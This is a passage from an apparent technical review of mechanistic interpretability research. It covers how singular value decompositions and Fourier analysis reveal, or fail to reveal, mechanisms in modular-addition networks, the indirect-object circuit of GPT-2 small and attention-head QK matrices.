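Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, decomposed the weight matrices themselves in a different network trained to add modulo 113. This network was recurrent, meaning it read one token at a time and updated a single hidden vector. It needed only the first 12 singular terms of its unembedding matrix for perfect accuracy. The singular vectors of those terms formed six consecutive pairs, each dominated by one frequency, which is close to the best result one could hope for from an SVD.

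The embedding matrix also needed only 12 terms, but their vectors did not separate the frequencies. The first was roughly

0.65 sin₄₇ + 0.4 cos₄₇ + 0.5 cos₂₉

so it combined two circles that the algorithm uses separately. Near-equal singular values could explain this, as could circles that the embedding writes along directions that aren't perpendicular. The separation in the unembedding matrix also varied between training runs.

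Rangamani's deletions show how redundancy can hide a mechanism. Removing any one frequency from the unembedding matrix left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so testing them only one at a time might suggest that none of them mattered. Removing three reduced accuracy to 87.3%, four to 28.3%, and all six to chance. In the embedding matrix, where the singular vectors were mixed, deleting the components related to one frequency also weakened others.

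Nanda and colleagues avoided the mixing by using a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each of the 56 frequencies a matrix contains. Its waves are fixed in advance, so frequencies of nearly equal strength stay separate. But choosing these waves requires knowing the modulus and the order of the numbers. Nobody knows the corresponding basis for most of what a language model does, which is why an SVD is attractive in those cases.

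Analyzing one matrix can overstate its contribution even in the correct basis. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network contains a sixth frequency, 31, that looks like part of the algorithm from the embedding alone, but the network's neurons don't use it. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in an earlier account of the work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, say they don't know why.

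### A product that no matrix contains

The hard part of the algorithm is the multiplication in step 2. Nanda and Lieberum point out that the steps before and after it are linear. The embedding can store any function of a single number as a lookup table, and one matrix can turn the products into scores for all the answers.

No weight matrix can multiply cos wa by cos wb. A matrix that acts on the embeddings of a and b can only produce sums of the form f(a) + g(b), so changing a has the same effect whatever b is. The product cos wa cos wb can't be written this way, because the effect of changing a reverses when cos wb changes sign.

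A chain of matrices of any length can't do the task either. It would give each answer c a score f_c(a) + g_c(b). For any fixed a, the correct answer takes every value exactly once as b varies, and the same holds for any fixed b as a varies. The sum of the correct answers' scores over all 12,769 pairs therefore includes every f_c(a) and every g_c(b) exactly once. So does the sum for the answers that are one too high. The two totals are equal, so the correct answer cannot have the higher score on every pair.

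The network multiplies in two places. In attention, each value vector is multiplied by an attention weight that itself depends on the inputs. Two of the four heads approximately compute products of cosines and sines this way, while the other two mainly amplify the embeddings. The rest happens in the ReLU neurons. Nanda and Lieberum give the approximation

ReLU(0.5 + cos wa + cos wb) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos wa + 0.695 cos wb + 0.43 cos wa cos wb

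The neuron's input is a sum, but its output contains the product. The output weights combine many neurons so that the unwanted terms cancel.

An analyst who decomposed every matrix separately would find waves over the input numbers at the network's input and waves over the answers at its output. Their matching frequencies would strongly suggest that the network adds angles, but the singular vectors would not show how it does so, or even that any neuron's output depends on a + b.

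### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues described two ways to compute modular sums from the same circles. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every token the same fixed attention weight, which left the MLP as its only nonlinear step.

They call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock, because it adds angles the way one adds hours. It multiplies cosines and sines to find a point on the circle at angle w(a + b). Their alternative, the Pizza, starts by averaging the two embeddings, which needs no multiplication. The average is the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

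cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 (8 + 8 = 16, which is 4 modulo 12), and every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. So the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the same result at both ends of the line, since 2 becomes 4 and 8 becomes 16. This takes an operation like the absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

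The two algorithms give different scores to an answer c:

- Clock: cos w(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

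Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. Their first measure compares how the output responds to small changes in the two embeddings. In the Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the responses are the same and their cosine similarity is 1. The second groups input pairs by their difference a − b and compares the variation in the correct answer's score within groups to its variation over all pairs. The ratio of the two should be low for the Pizza, whose scores depend on a − b.

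They also ran a causal test that is itself a truncated SVD. They replaced the embedding matrix with a version that kept only its leading principal components, two for each circle:

| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of responses to a and b | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation at equal a − b | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle, the accuracy of the fixed-attention network fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The SVD helped isolate the circles, but both networks' embeddings consisted of circles, so one could not tell from their singular vectors which formula would fit.

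### How the neurons double an angle

The weights do contain the angle doubling, but only in the relation between two matrices. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed attention and found that nearly every neuron mainly used one frequency for both its input and its output, and that the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. Up to scale, a neuron with input phase φ computes ReLU(cos(θ − φ)), where θ is the midpoint's angle, and adds that value times cos(wc − 2φ) to the score of each answer c.

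The phases were also spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − wc)

Since 2θ = w(a + b), this is the score the network needs. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues used this account to bound the error of the MLP's output without running every input through it. They found the same structure in 150 other transformers.

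The SVD does not show this, just as it did not show the absolute value in the two-neuron network. For a group of neurons with evenly spread phases, the input matrix writes the patterns cos φ and sin φ across the neurons, and the output matrix reads the patterns cos 2φ and sin 2φ. The input patterns are again perpendicular to the output patterns, and comparing each neuron's input and output phases reveals the connection between them.

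### One algorithm or two?

Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms in trained networks. Yip and colleagues noted that networks thought to use the Pizza often produced scores closer to the Clock's. They found that these networks also pair each main frequency with a secondary one twice as high, which compensates for the Pizza's weak spots. Numbers opposite each other on the main circle share a point on the secondary one.

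McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one general strategy, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets one identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. A network's neurons respond instead to groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle of one frequency, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer that fits them all. They prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the correct answer a clear margin over the others, and they found about this many in networks of both types. The Clock and the Pizza can still be different ways of carrying out this general strategy.

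Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally. They model the input to each first-layer neuron as

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

and prove that the inputs to a group of such neurons form one of two shapes. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the inputs form a two-dimensional disc, the same one that averaging produces in the Pizza. If the two phases are independent, they form a torus in four dimensions. The researchers downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For the group of neurons they examined in each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and both groups formed the disc.

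They also trained 703 networks of each of four types. The phases in networks with ordinary and fixed attention had very similar distributions, and neither of Zhong and colleagues' two measures always separated the types. But the small difference in phases was statistically significant, and the first measure differed strongly between the types on average. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received a term in a + b directly, so attention had already done some multiplication. This is strong evidence that the two types share most of their mechanism, but weaker evidence that their mechanisms are identical.

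This may be consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that neurons compute products. They described neurons after the ReLU, while the newer model describes the input to the ReLU, and the ReLU can create a product from a sum. The newer model does suggest that attention contributes less to the multiplication than the Clock account implied.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the Clock and the Pizza are no longer good examples of trained networks combining the same circles by unrelated algorithms. Even so, the embedding's singular vectors don't determine how a network combines the embeddings. In the same study, networks that added the two embeddings produced discs and networks that concatenated them produced tori, although both started from points on circles. Principal component analysis could distinguish these cases because the researchers applied it to the neurons' inputs over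 all pairs (a, b), after using a Fourier transform to group the neurons by frequency.

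## Tracing a signal between attention heads in GPT-2 small

The modular-addition network has one layer and one task. In a language model, a signal may pass through several layers before it affects the output, and a single weight matrix shows only how the signal is written or how it is read. Researchers have traced such a signal in GPT-2 small as the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

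Wang, Variengien and colleagues built this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80%, presumably because the right name must score above every other token, not just the subject.

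### The heads that solve the task

A label such as "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0. Wang and colleagues found the relevant heads by path patching. They replaced what one head passes to another with what it would have passed in a similar sentence about other people, then measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. They found 26 heads of seven kinds, which carry out three main steps:

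1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat.
2. At the last word, four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and write a signal into the residual stream.
3. The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) read this signal through their queries. It lowers their attention to "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

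The inhibition signal carries the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads and replaced the outputs of all others with averages, the model retained 87% of its preference for the correct name. The account is still incomplete. Disabling all the name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

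All these findings came from running the model. They make a good test for methods that use only the weights, because researchers already know which heads those methods should find connected.

### Why scores for whole matrices are noisy

Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for this purpose. Let W be the OV matrix of the earlier head and R the matrix through which the later head reads the stream. The score is

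C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ here means the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the signal enters the later head's values, R is that head's OV matrix. For keys, R is the QK matrix, and for queries it is the transposed QK matrix. A high score means that the directions the earlier head writes are the ones the later head reads.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) computed this score for pairs of heads in the indirect-object circuit. The pairs that exchange signals did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

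A formula from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, helps to explain why. Let q_ℓ be the share of W's squared singular values that belongs to its writing direction ℓ, let p_k be the corresponding share for R's reading direction k, and let θ_kℓ be the angle between the two directions. Then

C² = Σ p_k q_ℓ cos² θ_kℓ

so C² is a weighted average over every pair of directions. If the directions are unrelated, its expected value is 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. For GPT-2 small, that is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

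Suppose both matrices have 64 equally strong directions, and one of the writer's directions exactly matches one of the reader's. That pair is a perfect channel, but C² averages over 4,096 pairs, so if the other directions are unrelated, C² rises only from 0.0013 to about 0.0015. An increase this small would be hard to notice in a trained model, since Wang found that 47% of head pairs in GPT-2 small scored significantly above 1/d.

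The composition score does little better at finding the circuit's heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ranks all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and measures how well the top of the ranking picks out 36 heads with known roles in the task. A random ranking would get about 0.25 and a perfect one 1. Ranking by the composition score averaged 0.265, while ranking by a measure that ignores singular values and compares only the subspaces averaged 0.395.

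### One term of head 8.6

Merullo and colleagues split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 rank-one terms and scored each one separately. For a single term σuvᵀ, the composition score simplifies to

C = ‖Ru‖ / ‖R‖

The singular value cancels, so a term's C² depends only on how strongly the later head reads the direction the term writes to, not on the term's size. In the example above, the term that forms the channel now has a C² of 1/64, twelve times the chance level.

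The real heads gave a similar result. One term of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's terms when paired with name mover 9.9. Merullo and colleagues call this term 8.6.2. They number terms from 0 in descending order of singular value, so it has the third-largest singular value in its head. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant term, such as 7.9.6 in head 7.9 and 8.10.1 in head 8.10. In an earlier layer, two terms of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out for how strongly they matched 7.9.6. On long strings of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

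To test these channels, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score, the attention that head 9.9 pays to the indirect object minus the attention it pays to the first mention of the subject. They then deleted one term at a time. Deleting the best-matching term of an inhibition head usually reduced the score by 7–14%, although head 7.3 had little effect on its own. They also tried the reverse, keeping just one term in each inhibition head:

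| Terms kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.7 |
| The term that best matches head 9.9 | 0.3 |
| The term with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

An analyst who examined these heads separately, starting with the largest singular value, would have missed almost all of the signal, because the information needed to choose the right term was in the later head's matrix.

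### Changing the signal by hand

A rank-one term always writes along the same line, so changing a single number changes its output. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the direction that term 8.10.1 writes, using 100 sentences with the indirect object first and 100 with the subject first. Multiples of one sign reduced head 9.9's attention to the first name, and multiples of the other sign reduced its attention to the second, whichever name was correct. Doing the same with random heads and other terms had no such effect.

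The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the names in the sentence. The term therefore carries a position, as Wang and colleagues had found by patching. In this case, the positive and negative directions of the singular vector both have a meaning.

To check that the effect did not come from a dormant pathway, Merullo and colleagues swapped the channels' activations between paired sentences that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name and switched its choice in 35% of cases. On the same measures, a baseline from earlier work on this problem scored −8% and 0%, and a direction trained for this effect scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel also passes the check on real inputs, because its activations are positive or negative depending on which name the model should avoid.

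This is among the best evidence that individual singular vectors can track a mechanism. The controls did not include directions between singular vectors, so a slightly rotated direction might have worked as well or better. But a channel midway between several singular vectors would have given several terms similar scores, so the concentration in one term is some evidence for that term's direction.

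The method did not work for every connection. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant term between head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and head 5.5, which reads 4.11's signal through its keys to continue repeated patterns. But Wang's map of GPT-2 small, which scores whole matrices, ranks 4.11 as the strongest writer to the keys of every pattern-continuing head. A signal spread over many directions would explain both results, since it would raise the whole-matrix score without making any single term stand out.

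A high score is also not enough to tell what a connection does. Term 8.3.0 matched head 9.9 better than any other term from an earlier head, but it isn't part of the known circuit, and deleting it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seemed to attend to plausible continuations. For example, it attended much more to an earlier "book" after the word "reading" than it would have after "eating". Adding a large multiple of the term's writing direction raised 9.9's attention to the same tokens from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent. Merullo and colleagues did not settle what this connection does.

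They relied heavily on the known circuit to choose which heads to pair, and they could not compute the score for queries or keys in models with rotary position encoding. In Pythia-160m, which uses rotary encoding, they used path patching to locate an inhibition head and found that one of the head's terms carried most of the signal. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) also look for low-dimensional signals that attention heads read.

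### The Laundry List task

If the inhibition channel carries positions, it should matter in other tasks that involve choosing from a list. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that name several objects to buy, then repeat all but one in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last object.

Changing one inhibition term could move head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three terms together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, over a grid of values. With three or more objects, each object had its own wedge-shaped region of this three-dimensional space, where head 9.9 attended to it most. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up.

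Setting the three terms to values from the correct object's region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. Choosing the region requires knowing the answer's position, so the intervention tests the channel but is not a way to improve the model's performance on lists. The test is demanding because it uses a channel found on sentences with two names to control the model on a different task. The result supports the three-dimensional space as a whole, not the three directions individually.

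Merullo and colleagues suggest that crowding in this space causes the errors on longer lists. The improvement fits that explanation, but supplying the position by hand would also help if the model were failing earlier, when working out which object was missing.

### Masks over every singular direction

Ahmad and colleagues did not start from known connections. Their adjustable weights, or masks, covered every singular direction of GPT-2 small, with the biases added to each matrix as an extra row or column. The training minimized

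KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σ m

where p is the original model's distribution over next tokens, p_M is the masked model's, and the sum runs over all mask values m. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. The second term pushes the masks towards zero.

For OV and MLP matrices, a mask of zero replaces a direction's input with the input from a corrupted prompt (a similar sentence with a different answer) rather than deleting the direction. These masks therefore measure which directions carry the difference between the two prompts. A direction whose input is the same in both can get a mask of zero even if the model depends on it. In QK matrices, the mask scales the direction down.

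Ahmad and colleagues used three tasks. Besides the indirect-object task, they tested whether the model completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year, and whether it completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". These are the results:

| | Indirect object | Greater than | Gender pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions switched off, of those with nonzero singular values (%) | 91.32 | 95.21 | 96.81 |
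| Directions switched off, of all directions (%) | 98.66 | 99.26 | 99.51 |
| KL divergence | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| Accuracy, masked model | 0.70 ± 0.07 | not given | 0.75 ± 0.04 |
| Accuracy, original model | 0.79 ± 0.05 | not given | 0.77 ± 0.04 |
| Exact match | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |

On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the directions were enough for a KL divergence of 0.21. Exact match, apparently the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first, was 77%. The ranks of the matrices imply about 37,000 directions in total, so 9% is still about 3,200 directions. The 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit contain a similar number, although that circuit also leaves every MLP layer intact.

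Exact match on the greater-than task was only 33%. This may be less of a failure than it seems, because many years are valid answers and the two models could choose different ones. But the table doesn't report accuracy for this task, so we can't tell from it whether the masked model still chose later years.

Ahmad and colleagues report that their masks gave a substantially lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping random ones. They cite appendix B for the numbers, but the numbers aren't there. The reported advantage is plausible, because only the masks were trained for the task. However, both baselines also select from the singular vectors, so comparing against them doesn't show whether masks trained on a rotated basis would do as well.

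### Singular values and masks can disagree

In the gender task, the first singular direction of head 11.7's OV matrix has a large singular value, 22.07, but its mask was almost zero. Its token reading consists of "herself", "Her", "hers" and similar words. The average reading along it was 0.755 when the right answer was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", so it pushed towards feminine words by nearly the same amount either way. The first direction of head 10.9 has a similar token reading and a singular value of only 9.15, but its mask was 1, and its average reading changed from −0.273 for "he" to 0.652 for "she". Neither the singular value nor the word list distinguishes the direction that carries gender from the one that adds a constant, as one would expect if a direction's importance depends on how inputs vary along it.

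Ahmad and colleagues also tested the gender directions causally by swapping their average values for "he" and "she". At normal strength, this switched 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". Both figures reached 100% when they multiplied the change by five. They added the change directly to the final residual stream, so the test mostly confirms the token readings, as did deleting the "fire" vector in GPT-2 medium.

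In the greater-than task, a direction could give the relevant token a high attention score and still get a mask near zero. In head 9.1, direction 26 gave the starting year's last two digits the highest attention score in 90.9% of prompts, but its mask was 0.00003. Direction 59 did so in only 81.8% of prompts, yet its mask was 1. Several directions in that head favour the same token, so the model may not need all of them. An analyst could not have told from the attention scores alone which ones the masked model would keep.

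### Head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at the QK matrix of head 9.6, one of the three name movers. They gave three of its directions an interpretation:

| Direction, in order of singular value | Interpretation | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks the first token | 0.53 |
| 7 | Separates names from actions | 0.64 |
| 28 | Tracks names | 0.97 |

Of the three directions, those with larger singular values have lower masks. Direction 1 gives the first token a far higher score than any other token, and directions in other heads do the same on other tasks, so it has little to do with names. Keeping only the ten directions with the largest singular values would discard direction 28, which has the highest mask.

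The interpretation of direction 7 fits the evidence fairly well. It contributed +3.52 on average to the attention scores of names and −4.44 to those of verbs such as "went" and "gave". The head divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so this gap alone would make it attend about 2.7 times as much to a name as to a verb. But the contribution is σ(u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ), so its sign also depends on the attending position. If u·xᵢ were negative at some other kind of word, the same direction would favour verbs over names there.

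Direction 7 also barely distinguishes between the names. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", it contributed 2.87 for "Jerry" and 2.78 for "Mary".

The evidence for direction 28 is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues describe it as highlighting names regardless of their position, and give these scores:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| Names, first mention | 4.05 to 5.68 |
| Names, second mention | 2.07 to 3.69 |
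| "and" | 2.92 to 3.85 |
| "to" | 1.93 |
| "the" | 0.50 |
| "of" | 0.15 |

The word "and" scored higher than the second mentions of "Kevin" and "Marilyn", which both scored 2.07, and "to" scored nearly as high as those mentions. This would not happen if the direction simply tracked names. The first mentions of the names and the "and" between them come early in these sentences, so the direction may partly favour early tokens. Moving the names to a later clause, or replacing them with other nouns, could test this.

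None of the three interpretations explains how the head picks "Mary" over "John". According to Wang and colleagues, the inhibition heads supply the information for that choice through the query. The scores above show how direction 28 distinguishes between tokens the head might attend to, but they don't show which earlier head changes u·xᵢ, the reading at the attending position. Merullo and colleagues could trace that signal for head 9.9 because they compared its QK matrix with what the inhibition heads write.

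Ahmad and colleagues found one direction in another name mover, head 10.0, that scored the indirect object higher in about 54–59% of cases, which they describe as a partial bias towards the right answer. If the comparison is between two names, chance is 50%, so the direction could account for only a small part of the choice.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that analysing each matrix independently may hide behaviour that arises from interactions between components. Their masks can also only scale fixed singular vectors, and they suggest that letting the vectors change slightly might capture the task better. They say their central assumption, that singular directions correspond to interpretable subroutines with a causal role, "lacks formal justification". They write that the computation could instead be distributed across weaker directions or depend on interactions between them.

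## When singular vectors provably match features

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Franco and colleagues gave the formal justification that Ahmad and colleagues lacked, at least for QK matrices. They trained a small network with directly observable features, proved conditions under which a head's singular vectors align with the features it attends to, and checked two language models for signs of the same alignment.

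It is harder to explain how several features could match singular vectors at once, because features in superposition overlap and would first have to become perpendicular.

### A toy model with an attention head

Franco and colleagues started from the compression network of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which turns a list of feature strengths f into a token r = Wf and then computes an estimate f′ of the list from r. They added one attention head, which compares a query token r with several key tokens s. The head's QK matrix is Ω, so each key gets the score rᵀΩs.

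The researchers decide in advance which features the head should respond to. If f holds the strengths in the query token and g those in the key token, the target score is

Σ Tᵢⱼ fᵢ gⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the amount that feature i in the query and feature j in the key should add together. Training minimizes a sum of two losses:

‖f − f′‖² + λ · (cross-entropy between the target attention and the head's attention)

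The first loss penalises interference between features, and the second penalises attention that departs from the table T. W and Ω are trained together, so training can change the features as well as the singular vectors.

Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten opposite pairs, one for each dimension. The researchers then added a head meant to attend when feature 0 was in the query and feature 1 was in the key. After training, Ω had one large singular value, whose left singular vector pointed along feature 0 and whose right singular vector pointed along feature 1. Both features had become perpendicular to the other 18, which shared the remaining eight dimensions.

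A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions. The head had to detect 20 pairs of features, with targets falling steadily from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. If those 40 features were all perpendicular to one another, only ten dimensions were left for the other 60.

In a run with four pairs, the matches formed one at a time. The first left singular vector reached its feature by about step 1,500. The second kept turning until about step 4,000, and then its feature shifted abruptly, apparently because that reduced its overlap with the first. The match also held across a hundredfold range of λ, and with different numbers of features, smaller heads, and different context lengths and random starts. It failed when each feature was present in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs came up too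 rarely for the head to learn them.

### The theorem

The main theorem covers a single pair of features, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key, and treats all features as fixed. Let the columns of X be the features that can occur in query tokens and the columns of Y those that can occur in key tokens, all of length one. Their Gram matrices are Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. Franco and colleagues assume that:

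- each token is the sum of the features present in it, and every feature is present independently with the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1;
- the head chooses between at least two keys;
- Σ_X and Σ_Y are invertible, which holds if the features span the whole space;
- the head learns to copy the attention of a teacher head, whose QK matrix is α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ for some positive α.

Under these assumptions, the cross-entropy has a unique minimum, where Ω equals the teacher's matrix. The trained Ω therefore has rank one. Its left singular vector is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and its right singular vector to Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

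The proof is short. The cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if the head and the teacher produce the same attention on every input. The softmax gives the same attention only if the two sets of scores differ by a constant, so

rᵀ(Ω − Ω_teacher)(sⱼ − s₁) = 0

for every query r and every key sⱼ. Since r and sⱼ − s₁ vary in every direction, the matrix in the middle must be zero.

The formula for the singular vectors thus comes from the choice of teacher. An ideal teacher would score the pair x₁, y₁ as 1 and every other pair of features as 0. With more features than dimensions, a QK matrix generally can't produce these scores, and the teacher in the theorem is the closest approximation by least squares. A head trained on the ideal targets might learn a different matrix, which the theorem does not cover. The toy network was trained on ideal targets, though, and its singular vectors still matched.

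If the features are evenly spread, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity, so their inverses only rescale x₁ and y₁, and the match is exact. The pentagon meets this condition because its Gram matrix is 2.5·I. The SVD of the pentagon's own W cannot identify any of the five features. But a head trained by the theorem's procedure to detect feature 1 would have a singular vector exactly along it, because the head's use of that feature distinguishes it from the other four.

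Another theorem deals with several pairs. It takes a head whose leading singular vectors already match one pair, holds Ω fixed, and lets the features of a second pair change. The objective includes a penalty on the overlap between the two key features, which stands in for the toy network's reconstruction loss. Franco and colleagues prove that the second key feature ends up perpendicular to the first, as long as this doesn't raise the attention loss. The theorem explains what happened in the toy network, but it doesn't show whether training has a similar effect on the features of a language model.

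### Two features that overlap

A small example shows what happens when features are not evenly spread. Suppose only two features can occur in the query, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the head should respond to x₁. The Gram matrix Σ_X has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and

Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −1.33)

Scaled to length one, the singular vector is (0.6, −0.8). Compare it with the feature itself as a reading direction:

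| Direction | Reading of x₁ | Reading of x₂ | Angle from x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature x₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0° |
| Singular vector (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 53° |

A head that read along x₁ would respond to x₂ almost as strongly. The singular vector avoids this because it is orthogonal to x₂, but that puts it 53° from x₁. It therefore detects x₁ well but is a poor estimate of how the network represents x₁. Adding it to the residual stream would raise this head's score, but every other component that reads the stream would receive a vector quite different from x₁.

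Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X undoes the distortion, because Σ_X Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = x₁. In the example, Σ_X(0.6, −0.8) = (0.6, 0), which points along x₁.

But the head's weights don't contain Σ_X. If the two features had been (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular, a head that detects the first would have had the same left singular vector, and it would have matched the feature exactly. No one could distinguish the two cases using Ω alone. Under the theorem's assumptions, activation data can distinguish them, because the covariance of the query tokens is proportional to Σ_X. Features in a real network differ in frequency and strength and tend to occur together, so the covariance gives only an approximate correction. For example, if a detector were fitted by linear regression, multiplying by the covariance would return the feature mixed with others that usually occur with it.

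Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use activation data from the start. For each query, they take one key that matches it on a chosen feature and another that doesn't, with everything else the same. They average the query-key products qkᵀ separately for matching and non-matching keys, then compute the SVD of the difference between the two averages. This gives a subspace for that feature in the head's own space.

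In a toy head with two known multidimensional features, this method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both features. Swapping the keys' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to another, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, they overlapped and the method no longer recovered their dimensions correctly. The method also requires someone to choose a feature before the analysis begins, whereas much of the appeal of Ω's singular vectors is that they don't require this choice.

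### Unevenness, rotary encoding and crowded heads

Franco and colleagues measure unevenness by writing Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E) for N features in D dimensions and taking the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. Evenly spread features give 0, and the two-feature example gives 0.8. They prove a bound on the angle between singular vector and feature, but when both sides are equally uneven, the bound is informative only if that unevenness is below about 0.11. To estimate realistic values, they use directions from sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for the features of GPT-2 small. The unevenness ranges from 10 to 55 across layers, which is too high for the bound to be informative.

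They therefore tested such values in the toy model. They began with 20 evenly spread features in ten dimensions, stretched all of them along one random direction until the unevenness reached 50, and trained only the head, on four pairs. The mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X raised this similarity considerably.

The 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because each feature is scored by its best match among ten singular vectors, and even a random direction in ten dimensions has a best match of about 0.61 on average. Stretching the space in one direction is also a mild form of unevenness, because it leaves features perpendicular to that direction unchanged. The two-feature example is far less uneven than GPT-2, yet the cosine is only 0.6.

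Rotary position encoding gives a head a different QK matrix at every distance. Franco and colleagues took the distance-zero matrix of a toy head with rotary encoding and found that its singular vectors matched four pairs of features. Three pairs had targets that did not depend on position, and the fourth had a target that rose and fell with distance. Training had placed the first three pairs mostly in the slowly rotating planes, where position matters least, and the fourth in the plane that rotated at the same frequency as its target. This preliminary experiment suggests that the distance-zero matrix can reveal the features even when the head also uses other distances.

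Some of the trained heads had more pairs to detect than dimensions. In a head of dimension five, with up to ten pairs, most singular vectors still matched one feature each. The pairs with the lowest targets all shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish those pairs, so it could attend when the query feature of one met the key feature of another. An analyst could rely on the first few singular vectors of such a head, but not on the last.

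This division may depend on the targets, which were different for every pair in these experiments. Suppose two pairs of perpendicular features matter equally, so that Ω = σ(x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ). Its two nonzero singular values are equal, so the singular vectors identify the plane spanned by x₁ and x₂ but not the features themselves, even though the features meet every other condition for a match.

### Sparse attention scores in Pythia and GPT-2

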